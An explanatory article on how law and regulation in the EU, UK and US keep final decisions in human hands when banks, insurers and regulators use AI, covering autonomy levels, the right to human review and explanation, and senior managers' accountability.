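# Keeping final financial decisions in human hands when AI is used in finance and its regulation

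## What a final decision is in finance, and how AI can take part in it

Banks, insurers, investment firms and the authorities that supervise them use artificial intelligence (AI) to score borrowers, flag suspicious payments, place trades and examine firms' records. A final decision is the step that takes effect on someone unless a person or a court reverses it, such as when a bank refuses a loan, a payment leaves an account or a regulator fines a firm. Most of the work before that step is preparation, such as gathering documents, calculating a score or drafting a recommendation, and software has done a good deal of it for decades. In some areas, such as small consumer loans, software has long taken the final step as well. AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal by taking steps and using tools, let firms hand over more kinds of final steps, such as submitting an application, updating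 a customer's record or starting a payment.

### FinTech, RegTech and SupTech

FinTech (financial technology) covers financial services built on new technology and the firms that offer them, such as a bank that exists only as an app. RegTech is technology that helps firms meet their regulatory duties, for instance by checking customers' identities or compiling required reports. SupTech is technology that regulators use to supervise firms. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) coordinates the work of national financial authorities, and its *The Use of Supervisory and Regulatory Technology by Authorities and Regulated Institutions* (2020) classes RegTech and SupTech as applications of FinTech that differ in who uses them. For example, a program that searches transactions for signs of money laundering is RegTech when a bank uses it and SupTech when a regulator does.

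Both grew after the financial crisis of 2008. Laws such as the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the MiFID II directive in the European Union imposed heavier reporting duties, which left firms and authorities with far more data to handle. Cloud storage and machine learning helped them cope. In an FSB survey of its members, almost half of the authorities that replied named efficiency as their main reason for adopting SupTech, and AI was already the type of tool they deployed most. The FSB expected automation to reduce human error, but warned that people who depend heavily on such tools may watch the risks that are easy to measure and overlook the ones that matter.

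### Decisions about customers, in markets and about firms

A firm makes a decision about a customer when it grants or refuses credit, pays or rejects an insurance claim, or freezes an account. Each decision affects one identifiable person, who usually wants reasons and a way to object.

Firms also make decisions in markets, such as when a fund sells shares or a bank's trading desk changes the price at which it will buy a currency. Here no applicant is waiting for an explanation, and speed matters a great deal. The firm can undo a trade only by trading again at whatever price is then available. People control these decisions mostly by setting limits beforehand and being able to stop the system.

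A regulator makes a decision about a firm when it grants a licence, demands documents, imposes a fine or withdraws permission to trade. It is using public power against a party that can afford lawyers, and it usually takes weeks or months to decide. Requiring a person to approve each decision is therefore workable for fines, costly for loans and close to impossible for orders that a trading program sends many times a second.

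### The autonomy spectrum

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates the conduct of financial firms in the United Kingdom, asked its executive director Sheldon Mills to examine how AI could change retail finance by 2030. His review, *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), published in July, sorts uses of AI by the role they leave to the human: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. The review has no legal force. The accompanying web page, *AI and the future of retail financial services (The Mills Review)* (FCA, 2026), presents the review's seven recommendations as matters for the FCA's board to consider.

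Mills took the five roles from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* by Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), three researchers at the University of Washington. They define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, and treat it as a choice separate from the agent's capability. A very capable agent that must ask before each action has little autonomy, while a simple program that runs calculations unattended all day has a lot. A lender therefore cannot blame a high level of autonomy on the technology, since somebody chose it. The researchers also propose that an outside body test agents and certify the highest level at which each may run. A developer who gave the agent a new tool would have to renew the certificate.

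| Level and human role | Division of work, in Mills | Control the human keeps, in Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Operator | The human uses AI as a tool | Full control of the work |
| 2. Collaborator | Human and AI plan and act together | Can edit the AI's work and take over at any time |
| 3. Consultant | AI recommends and the human decides; elsewhere, AI leads and the human gives guidance | Can pause the AI and request changes, but may have no means of taking over |
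| 4. Approver | AI prepares actions and the human authorises them | Can approve or reject at set points |
| 5. Observer | AI acts within limits and the human monitors | Can read activity logs and switch the system off |

### One loan application at five levels

Suppose the owner of a small bakery asks a bank for £40,000 to replace an oven. The bank employs an underwriter, who judges whether to lend, and a head of credit, who runs the department.

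At level 1 the underwriter reads the file and asks the AI to summarise the accounts or explain an odd entry. If the summary omits a debt, the underwriter can still find it by opening the accounts. The underwriter alone makes the decision, and the baker can influence it by sending a missing document in time.

At level 2, the AI and the underwriter work together. The AI drafts a cash-flow forecast, the underwriter corrects its assumption about flour prices, and the AI reruns the numbers. The underwriter still controls the result because they can take the file back at any moment, but it may be hard to tell afterwards which parts of the judgement came from them.

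At level 3, the AI recommends refusing the bakery's loan, but it is unclear who decides. In his executive summary and his table of firms' activities, Mills says the human decides, so the underwriter can lend anyway. In his diagram of the spectrum, the AI leads and the human "gives guidance", which is closer to the original in Feng and colleagues, where the user comments and the agent carries on. His lending example, in which the AI recommends decisions on loans to small businesses and underwriters guide the "edge cases", does not settle the matter. If the bakery is an ordinary case, perhaps no underwriter looks at it closely, and whoever defined an edge case has the most influence over the outcome. A bank that reports its lending as level 3 therefore has not yet told its regulator whether a person decides.

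At level 4, the AI assesses the application, chooses an answer and prepares the letter, and the underwriter then authorises it or sends it back. The underwriter can change the outcome, but only where the bank has put a checkpoint. A bank worried about losses might require a signature on every offer but none on refusals, in which case nobody could reverse a refusal of the bakery's application before it went out. Feng and colleagues add that approvers who have lost interest tend to rubber-stamp, and that an agent that should seek approval for consequential actions may not reliably recognise them.

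At level 5, the AI receives the application, decides on it and pays out the loan if it approves it, all within limits the bank set in advance, such as a maximum loan size. Staff monitor approval rates and defaults, but no one at the bank changes the baker's outcome before it takes effect. The head of credit can tighten or loosen the limits for later applicants or turn the system off, but neither step reverses a refusal the baker has already received. Mills lets the observer step in when the system goes outside its limits, while Feng and colleagues let the observer only turn it off. In both cases, the baker has to ask for a reversal afterwards.

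Because Mills distinguishes autonomy from automation, his spectrum can fail to show that no human is involved in a decision. If a bank had already automated its loan assessments, replacing the old scoring formula with AI leaves the human role as it was, so he counts little change in autonomy. The bank could report no movement along the spectrum even though no person sees any of its applications. To learn whether a human has the final say, a regulator needs to know what role people had before the bank adopted AI, as well as how much that role has changed since.

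Mills found that most early uses of AI in retail finance kept people as operators or collaborators, and he expects few parts of the industry to become entirely autonomous. Customers can also hand over decisions to AI. Two American investment platforms, Robinhood and Public, let customers connect their own AI agents, which trade on criteria the customer has set.

### In the loop, on the loop, or answerable afterwards

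A human in the loop must approve each decision before it takes effect. The underwriter at level 1 is in the loop, and so is the underwriter at level 4 if every file stops for a signature. A human on the loop watches while the AI acts and can intervene, but how useful this is depends on how much time they have. Someone watching loan offers may be able to withdraw a bad one before the money moves, whereas someone watching instant payments will often learn of an error only after the money has gone. An executive who must explain a decision to the regulator a year later is accountable for it, even if they never saw the file and could not have stopped it.

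Mills argues that a firm that says a person remains in the loop must also specify what that person should do, what information they receive, when they can intervene, how they record disagreement and to whom they pass difficult cases. He reserves the term "meaningful human control" for cases where people understand the system, have authority over it and can override its recommendations.

One person may sign a decision, another may have the power to override the AI system, and a third party may be legally liable. In the level 4 bakery example, the underwriter signs the refusal, but the bank's internal rules may let only the head of credit lend against the system's recommendation. The underwriter can then only sign or ask a superior, so a law that required only a human signature could be met by someone with no power to approve the loan. Liability rests with the bank and, under the UK's Senior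 Managers Regime, which makes named executives personally answerable for their areas, with the director responsible for lending, although higher autonomy makes that responsibility harder to exercise. The software cannot be liable. Mills cites the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, on the point that AI systems have no legal personality and cannot be sued or prosecuted. The company that supplies the model can alter thousands of outcomes with an update, but the bank remains responsible for the results.

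### Why people want a human final say

The most familiar reason for leaving the decision to a person is that some cases are unusual. If roadworks closed the street outside the bakery for five months, its accounts would resemble those of a failing business, and a model trained on past accounts would probably classify it as one. A person can look up when the road reopened. Mills says more generally that a model can perform well on average and still be unreliable in the cases that matter most to customers, and that its output can be plausible but wrong. This supports a human decision only if the reviewer, the person who sees the AI's output and can change it, has the time and information to notice the roadworks. Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, poorly informed or too ready to accept the model's output.

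People also want someone to be accountable for a decision, and someone with the authority to hear an appeal. In April 2026 Yonder Consulting surveyed 5,026 UK adults for Mills about three hypothetical AI services. Of these adults, 36 per cent said they would definitely or probably use an AI that reviewed their finances and made recommendations. The share was 30 per cent for one that also acted but asked permission each time, and 20 per cent for one that acted alone on goals they had set. The larger drop came from removing the request for permission. In the same survey, 67 per cent were concerned about a lack of protection if something went wrong. These are stated intentions about services that would manage the respondent's own money, so they are weak evidence of how people feel when a bank's AI decides about them.

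Mills notes that if several lenders rely on similar models, they may make similar decisions and could all withdraw credit from the same group of customers. Human reviewers at each bank might break this pattern, but they are better at catching occasional bad decisions than errors shared across banks. They would have to disagree with the model fairly often, and each would see only their own bank's share of the problem, which may look like noise.

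### What it costs

Each human check adds labour costs and delay. Mills expects AI to make it worthwhile for firms to serve customers who have so far cost too much to serve. Compulsory review of every file would reduce that gain, probably for small borrowers first. Delay can also cause harm. Mills expects attackers to run cyber-attacks at machine speed by 2030, and a defence that waits for human approval would be too slow to stop them.

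Human underwriters can also be tired, inconsistent or prejudiced, and some of the bias in lending models comes from records of past human decisions. Feng and colleagues accept that, in select situations, a developer may be able to show that human intervention leads to a worse final result than the agent would have produced alone.

Mills expects firms to compromise by basing the choice on risk and reversibility. They would automate what is routine and easy to undo, and keep stronger controls, including human approval, for actions that involve large sums or matter a good deal to the customer. The bakery example shows that these criteria leave much open to interpretation. The bank can reverse a refusal next month at little cost to itself, so by one reading the decision is safe to automate, but the baker needs the oven now.

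### Legislation, transparency and security

Regulators use legislation, transparency and security to keep final decisions with people. Legislation can give customers a right to a human decision and make firms and named managers answer for what their systems do. Transparency, through explanations and records, gives reviewers something to check the AI's output against and gives customers grounds to contest it. Security controls limit what an AI system can access, spend or send without permission, and let staff stop it when it goes wrong.

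## The customer's right to a human decision and an explanation

Under certain conditions, EU law gives a customer whom a bank or insurer has turned down the right to have a person review the decision and the right to an explanation. The United Kingdom inherited the EU's rules and has since loosened them, so firms there can automate more decisions but must still have a person review them on request. US federal law entitles a refused borrower to specific reasons but lets the lender leave the decision to software.

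### Article 22 of the GDPR

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is the EU's main privacy law. Its Article 22 gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of such a decision.

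The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the credit agency involved, that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle. A firm can therefore break it even if no customer objects, although the word "right" suggests that customers have to claim the protection.

A firm may still leave the decision to software if this is necessary for a contract with the customer, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the customer has explicitly consented. A firm that relies on a contract or consent must let the customer obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. Where a law authorises the automation, that law must contain safeguards, which the CJEU took to include at least the same rights. In these cases, Article 22 allows a lender to refuse an application before any employee has seen it, as long as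 an employee will reconsider it when the applicant asks.

Insurers face a tighter rule when they use medical information. Article 22 bars solely automated decisions based on health data and other sensitive categories unless the customer has explicitly consented or a law permits the processing for reasons of substantial public interest. A life insurer that sets premiums automatically from applicants' medical histories therefore cannot rely on the contract alone to justify doing so.

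Article 22 protects people, not companies. If the bakery from the earlier example is a limited company, the article does not cover the refusal of its loan unless the bank also scored the owner personally. The article does apply if the baker trades in their own name.

The word "solely" leaves a loophole, since a bank could have an employee approve the system's decisions without reviewing them. The EU's data protection authorities tried to close it in guidelines they revised in 2018. They advised that token human involvement does not count, and that the reviewer must consider the relevant data and have the authority and competence to change the decision. The guidelines do not bind courts, but the CJEU has drawn on them.

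### When the score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to the borrower in the SCHUFA case, whom the court papers call OQ, after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, passed on negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held and asked it to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it would not disclose the factors or their weights, which it regarded as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. The data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020, so she went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden.

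The Wiesbaden court saw a gap in the law. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its score. The lender would have to explain the refusal but could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The court asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU ruled that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, it is solely automated, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The judges read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay. Nobody disputed that software produced the score. The effects were significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks refused a consumer's loan in almost all cases when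 the score was low. The CJEU added that a narrower reading would let firms avoid Article 22 by having one company calculate the score and another issue the lending decision.

SCHUFA's argument has some merit. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) separates prediction, recommendation, decision and execution, and under that scheme a credit score is a prediction. The CJEU looked instead at how banks used the score. A 2023 commentary on Verfassungsblog, a constitutional law site, notes that whether a score could be a decision was less clear than whether the other conditions were met, and that the judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave.

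Whether the ruling applies therefore depends on how strongly a lender draws on the score, which can differ from one bank to the next. A lender that weighs the score against income and account history, and often lends despite a low score, may not be drawing on it strongly. The judges set no percentage above which following a score counts as drawing strongly on it. An agency's legal duties depend on how its clients use its scores, which it may be unable to observe.

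Where Article 22 does apply, the agency must qualify for one of its exceptions. Germany had a law on credit scoring, but the Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that it met the requirements for an exception, because the law regulated the use of scores and not their creation. The CJEU also held that a national law authorising such scoring must respect the GDPR's general principles and cannot fix in advance how to balance the interests of the agency and the borrower.

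The judges treated the agency as making the decision, so they did not need to say how much a bank employee must do before a refusal no longer counts as solely automated.

### What a firm must explain

A right to contest a decision is of little use to customers who do not know what led to it. Article 15 of the GDPR therefore lets a person ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision. The CJEU settled what this means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a dispute over a €10-a-month mobile phone contract. The phone company had turned down a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as a poor risk.

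The judges held that CK was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles the agency had actually applied to her personal data to reach the result, and that she had to be able to understand which of those data it had used. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise or easy to follow. An agency must provide an adequate explanation even if its model is complicated.

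The CJEU suggested that a national court might accept an explanation that tells the customer how far different data would have changed the result. For instance, an agency could tell an applicant that the score would have passed the threshold if a missed payment in March had not been on file. The applicant could then show that the payment was made or wait until the entry expires. The judges did not address the technical problem of whether such statements faithfully describe a complex model.

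Dun & Bradstreet, like SCHUFA, had invoked trade secrets. Austrian law supported it, since it generally ruled out access that would reveal a business secret. The CJEU found this rule incompatible with the GDPR. A firm that believes an explanation would expose its secrets, or other people's data, must give the material to the data protection authority or the court. The authority or court, not the firm, then weighs the interests and decides how much the customer may see, which may not include the formula.

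An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought CK should receive the personal data used, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answer, the expert would also have required a list of scores produced under the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The CJEU did not give customers all of this. Such detail is closer to what an auditor needs than to what a phone customer can use, but without something like it, CK has to trust the agency's account or persuade an authority to check it.

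### How long an explanation can take

CK had good reason for distrust. Dun & Bradstreet had told her that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting", and the information it supplied indicated that her credit standing was very good. The Vienna court saw clear signs that this was untrue, because the assessment sent to the phone company had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The CJEU held that if the Vienna court established this discrepancy, Dun & Bradstreet would have to explain it.

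CK had won her case long before that. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to disclose the logic of the assessment, the agency appealed, and in October 2019 the Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had broken the law. That judgment became final. The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing it, then refused, saying that Dun & Bradstreet had already met its obligation, although the company had provided nothing further since the judgment. CK sued again. In 2022 the new court referred questions to the CJEU, which suspended the case until it had decided SCHUFA. The CJEU ruled in February 2025, more than five years after the judgment in CK's favour, and the case still had to go back to Vienna.

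An authority can also punish a firm directly, so the customer does not have to enforce an order. In 2025 Hamburg's data protection authority fined a financial company that had automatically refused credit-card applications without properly explaining why. A fine gives other lenders a reason to prepare explanations in advance, but it does not reverse the refusals.

### Credit and insurance under the AI Act

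The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates the systems that firms use as well as the decisions they make. Annex III classes some uses as high-risk, including assessing individuals' creditworthiness and assessing risk and setting prices for individuals in life and health insurance. Lawmakers reasoned in the recital on credit (reproduced at artificialintelligenceact.eu) that scores determine people's access to money and to services such as housing and electricity, and that scoring may perpetuate old patterns of discrimination.

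The European Commission explained its reading of the list in *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026). According to the law firm William Fry's summary, *High risk AI in financial services*, a credit-scoring model for consumer loans or mortgages is high-risk whether the lender runs it or buys the scores from someone else. A system that only sets the price of a loan is not high-risk unless pricing and scoring are part of a single process. Pricing for life and health insurance is on the list in its own right. The list does not cover motor or home insurance.

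Annex III also leaves out systems for detecting financial fraud. Mondaq's reprint of *High risk AI in financial services* explains that this exclusion applies when fraud detection is the system's main purpose, and that tools against money laundering ordinarily fall outside the list too, unless they are also used to assess creditworthiness. Someone whose bank freezes their account on a false suspicion may be worse off than someone who cannot get a loan, but the high-risk rules protect only the would-be borrower. The account holder must rely on Article 22 of the GDPR, which contains no general exception for fraud but lets national law authorise automated fraud checks.

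Article 14 requires developers of high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them. These people must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Article 26 requires the lender or insurer using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system's performance, keep its logs, and tell applicants that it is using high-risk AI to make decisions about them or to help make them.

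Neither article requires a person to approve each loan. A bank that lends at level 5 of Mills's spectrum, where software decides and staff monitor, could comply if those staff were competent and able to intervene. In EU law, Article 22 of the GDPR can instead entitle an individual applicant to a human review.

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation. According to RGPD's *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*, a person has this right when a firm makes a decision about them "on the basis of the output" of a high-risk system listed in Annex III, except those in one category. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The firm must then explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision.

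The right in Article 86 covers decisions that the GDPR misses because it does not require the decision to be solely automated, so a bank cannot avoid it by adding an employee to the process. It also binds the lender, the firm the customer has dealt with. But it does not entitle the customer to a new decision or a human review. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, campaigned for the right. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) argues that the explanation must enable consumers to challenge a decision effectively, which would make Article 86 considerably stronger than a duty to describe what happened.

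### When the AI Act's duties begin

Lenders and insurers do not yet have to comply with Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, moved the start of these duties for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Lawmakers explained that technical standards were late and that member states had been slow to set up the responsible authorities.

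Some scoring systems will be exempt for longer. The amended Article 111 exempts systems that a firm put on the market or into service before the start date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. According to the amending regulation's preamble, the exemption extends to later copies of the same type and model. A lender could therefore buy a scoring product in 2029 and have none of the high-risk duties, provided the developer had first sold it before December 2027 and had not significantly changed its design since. Lenders refit credit models as borrowers' behaviour changes. The preamble does not specify whether refitting a model on new data counts as a significant design change, and firms have an incentive to argue that it does not.

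Whether Article 86 already applies is less certain. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a Commission page showing the law as at 27 July 2026, places the article in Chapter IX, and the amendments postponed only parts of Chapter III. The consolidated text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* keeps 2 August 2026 as the general starting date, so on the plain wording customers already have this right to an explanation.

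A bank could make two arguments against a request for an explanation under Article 86. First, the provision that classifies Annex III systems as high-risk is in the postponed part of Chapter III, so arguably no system is yet high-risk for the purposes of Article 86. Second, the exemption for older systems covers the whole regulation, which on a literal reading includes the right to an explanation. Until a court settles the point, a refused borrower is safer relying on the GDPR.

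The duty to promote AI literacy already applies, but lawmakers weakened it in the same amendments. Firms once had to ensure that staff who used AI understood it well enough. Now they must take measures to support that understanding, but they need not guarantee that any individual employee reaches a particular level.

### The United Kingdom's test of meaningful involvement

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU and later replaced its version of Article 22 through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new provisions, *Automated individual decision-making*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in making it. This made law a test that the EU's authorities had only recommended. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relies on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. Ministers can make regulations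 that further specify what counts as meaningful involvement.

The larger change is the removal of the general prohibition. A UK lender no longer needs a contract, a law or the customer's explicit consent to automate a significant decision, although it must still have a lawful basis for using the data. The stricter conditions still apply to sensitive data such as medical records, so they matter more to life insurers than to most lenders. But a firm that automates such a significant decision must give the customer information about it and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result.

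The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law in the UK, had already addressed token reviews under the old Article 22. In its guidance on AI, it expects reviewers to weigh the system's recommendation, consider other relevant factors and have the authority to go against the recommendation. The new test fits that approach. To show meaningful involvement, a bank would need evidence of all three, as well as the reviewer's name on file.

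UK courts may take the SCHUFA judgment into account but need not follow it, because the CJEU gave it after Brexit. A British credit agency could therefore still argue that it only makes predictions. The customer would probably have a better argument against the bank, since a bank employee who adds nothing to the agency's score is not meaningfully involved in the decision.

### Reasons without a human in the United States

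The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the federal rules under it, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal, generally within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The applicant is entitled to the specific principal reasons, such as too little income for the amount requested or a short credit history. A lender may not say only that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. These requirements apply whether a person or a program made the decision, but the applicant has no federal right to have a person reconsider it.

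If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires it to identify the agency and disclose any credit score it used, along with the main factors behind that score. The lender must also tell the applicant that the agency did not make the decision and cannot give the reasons for it. SCHUFA likewise argued that it did not make the decision, but the EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument. Insurers must send a similar notice when a consumer report leads them to refuse cover or charge more, but the credit rules on specific reasons do not apply to them.

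The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency for consumer lending, issued circulars in 2022 and 2023 on how these duties apply to AI. In its view, lenders may not use a model so complex that they cannot identify the specific reasons for a refusal. It also warned lenders against picking the nearest item from its sample checklist when the real reason was something else. For example, a lender whose model marked an applicant down for where they shopped could not tick "insufficient income".

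The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The statute and Regulation B remained, so lenders must still give specific and accurate reasons. But lenders no longer have official guidance that complexity is no excuse, and applicants can no longer quote it. A court could reach the same conclusion from the text of the law, but only if someone brought a case.

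Some states go further, though not usually for bank loans. Under a Minnesota privacy law in force since July 2025, people can question the result of profiling that significantly affects them, learn the reason for it and, where feasible, learn what they could have done to get a different decision. This last explanation resembles the one the CJEU suggested in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. But the Minnesota law exempts banks and credit unions, which leaves their borrowers with the federal rules.

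### One refused loan

Suppose the baker now applies as a private customer for a loan to replace the kitchen at home. A credit agency sends the bank a score below the bank's threshold, so the bank's software drafts a refusal. A clerk sees the baker's name, the score and a "confirm" button, and presses it. Over the past year, the bank's clerks have confirmed 98% of such refusals.

| | EU | UK | US |
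|---|---|---|---|
| Does the clerk make it a human decision? | Probably not; the agency's score is itself likely to be an automated decision | Probably not, because the clerk adds nothing to the score | The law does not ask |
| May the bank refuse in this way? | Only under an exception to Article 22, and the agency needs one too | Yes, with safeguards | Yes |
| What can the baker find out? | How the agency used the baker's data to reach the score, and the logic of the bank's refusal if that was also automated | Information about the decision | The bank's specific reasons, the score and the main factors behind it |
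| Can the baker insist on a human review? | Yes, under the usual exceptions | Yes | No |

In the EU the baker may have to write to both the agency and the bank for a full explanation, because the agency may not know the bank's threshold and the bank does not know how the agency calculated the score. In the US a single letter from the bank should cover most of this, and the baker does not have to ask for it.

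Now suppose the bank gives its clerks the full file, half an hour for each application and the power to lend, and they overturn one refusal in five. The baker is better off, because someone with authority has considered the case, but may have fewer rights under the GDPR. The score no longer leads to refusal in almost all cases, so it may not count as a decision, and the bank's own refusal is no longer solely automated. The baker would then lose the right to a further human review and to an explanation of the logic. The UK safeguards would no longer apply, for the same reason, but the American notice would not change.

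The EU has partly filled this gap for consumers. Its 2023 directive on consumer credit, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets a borrower request an explanation and a human review whenever a lender's credit assessment involves automated processing of personal data, even if a person took part in the assessment. The directive does not cover business loans, so the baker could use these rights for the kitchen loan but not for a loan for the bakery's oven.

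A regulator who wanted to know whether the first clerk's involvement was meaningful would start with the 98 confirmations, but these could mean either that the clerk presses the button without thinking or that the score is right nearly every time. Checking whether the clerk had enough time, information and authority would help, but it wouldn't settle the question. Legislators can require competent reviewers, and judges can refuse to count token ones, but neither can establish whether competent reviewers change outcomes, or change the right ones. That takes evidence about how people behave when a machine has already given them an answer, such as the results of the European Commission's experiment on human oversight.

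## What regulators require of firms and their managers

Financial regulators hold a bank, and in some countries a named executive, responsible for what happens to the customer, whatever tool the bank used. They also expect the bank to test its models and set limits on their use before relying on them. They rarely specify which employee must decide on a loan. Regulators use these rules to influence how the bank sets up its lending, whereas data protection law gives borrowers rights they can use after being refused a loan.

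### The case for personal responsibility

In *Regulating AI in Finance* (2020), the legal scholars Zetzsche, Arner and two colleagues argued that regulators could not control AI in finance through outside supervision alone, for three reasons. Developers, users, regulators and customers know very different amounts about what an algorithm can do. An algorithm can behave differently when given different data. AI systems also interact, so two firms' programs that are harmless alone can together produce effects that neither firm expected. Even an authority with unlimited money and expertise would struggle with these problems.

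Zetzsche and colleagues proposed relying on the managers in charge instead. After the 2008 crisis, regulators in several countries had begun to hold individual managers responsible for their areas, including their staff, outside contractors and IT. The scholars saw AI as part of this responsibility. If an AI system causes harm, the manager's defence will be evidence of having investigated it before buying it and insisted that someone could explain it, which gives the manager a motive to do both. The scholars wanted regulators to add specific duties of due diligence and explainability. In some cases they also wanted an independent committee to review a firm's AI, on top of the usual checks by business units, risk and compliance staff, and internal auditors.

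They called this putting the human in the loop, but by "human" they meant an executive who may never see a customer's file. If the bakery's bank followed their advice, its director of lending would answer for the system that refused the loan, but the refusal could still go out without anyone looking at it.

Their argument is theoretical, and it assumes that managers can find out what regulators cannot. That is plausible when the bank's own staff built the model, since the manager can question them and delay the launch until the answers are good enough. It is less plausible when the bank rents a general-purpose language model, because the manager may know little more about how it works than the regulator does. Personal responsibility still gives the manager a reason to reject the model or limit it to tasks where staff can easily spot its errors.

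### How the Senior Managers Regime works

The UK applied its Senior Managers Regime to banks in 2016 and extended it to most other financial firms by the end of 2019. A firm divides its business into areas and gives each to a senior manager, whom the regulators must approve. A Statement of Responsibilities records what that manager answers for. The FCA runs the regime with the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and insurers.

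According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the regulators can act against a senior manager on either of two grounds. The first is that the firm broke a rule in the manager's area and the manager did not take the steps that someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. The second is that the manager broke the regulators' conduct rules, which require managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that the business is under effective control and complies with regulation. Where the Consumer Duty applies, managers must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers.

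To hold a manager liable, the regulator therefore has to show that the manager fell short of what a competent person in the role would have done at the time. A bad outcome alone is not enough. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had acted reasonably, but it dropped the idea before the regime began.

In 2023 the PRA fined Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of TSB bank, £81,620 after a failure of technology that the bank did not fully control. TSB had moved its customers in 2018 to a new IT platform run by Sabis, a sister company, and many of them could not use their accounts properly for weeks. The PRA found that Abarca had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that TSB supervised Sabis adequately, and in particular that TSB had not obtained enough assurance that Sabis was ready to run the platform. The case did not involve AI, but a bank that buys a credit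 model depends on its supplier's assurances in much the same way. A director who accepts the supplier's accuracy figures without asking how the supplier obtained them is taking a similar risk.

The regime also requires senior managers to take reasonable steps to ensure that they delegate to "an appropriate person" and oversee that person effectively. Software is not a person, so a director of lending who lets an AI agent decide loan applications would be wise to name an employee who is responsible for the agent day to day.

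The UK has no separate senior management role for AI, so it can be unclear which senior manager is responsible for an AI system. In a large bank, the chief operations officer typically answers for technology, the chief risk officer for model controls, and another executive for lending. If a lending model refuses too many seasonal businesses, each of the three can blame another's area unless the bank has already set out in writing who is responsible.

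Managers cannot use a model's complexity as an excuse. WilmerHale's *AI and the UK Financial Conduct Authority* (2026) gives the law firm's reading of the FCA's position, which is that firms remain accountable and that a lack of explainability does not excuse a breach. HCR Law's *FCA’s AI regulation of industry impacts* (2026) reports that some in the industry find it unduly burdensome to hold managers to account for systems they do not fully understand, and that the FCA replies that senior managers can reasonably be expected to understand them. The FCA's position is easier to defend if "understanding" means knowing what the system is for, where it fails and who is monitoring it, rather than being able to explain its mathematics, which few bank directors could do even for an older credit scorecard.

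### Where the regime comes under strain

Mills agreed with most respondents to his review that the Senior Managers Regime will work while people act as operators, collaborators or consultants, the first three levels of his autonomy spectrum. He expects problems once people only approve what the AI has prepared or observe what it does. He reached similar conclusions about the Consumer Duty, but expects problems to arise earlier with the rules on operational resilience, which require firms to keep important services running through disruptions.

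| | Levels 1 and 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior Managers Regime | Works | Works, but people may need to challenge the AI's output effectively | Accountability stays clear, but oversight becomes harder | Firms will probably struggle to show meaningful human control |
| Consumer Duty | Works | Works, though personalised offers raise questions about fair value | Customers' consent and understanding become harder to show | Good outcomes become hard to show, and one-off consent may not be enough |
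| Operational resilience | Firms start to depend on the same few suppliers | A firm's own precautions may no longer be enough | One failure may disrupt several firms at once | Failures may spread quickly across firms and markets |

The difficulty with the Senior Managers Regime at levels 4 and 5 is mostly in proving that a director had control. A director whose underwriters decide on each loan can point to their training, their notes and the cases they referred upwards. When an agent makes the decisions, the director needs other evidence, such as test results, limits and alerts. Some of it will have to come from suppliers, and it can go out of date as the model's behaviour drifts. Mills warns that the regulator may be unable to tell who was responsible in practice, or that the responsible person may have been unable to exercise meaningful control. The Statement of Responsibilities would still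 name someone, but a tribunal might hesitate to uphold a fine against a director who could not have known what the model would do.

Mills rates accountability at level 3 as clear because he assumes that the human decides. But he also describes level 3 as the AI leading and underwriters only giving guidance. In that case, the underwriters' director probably faces problems closer to those of level 4.

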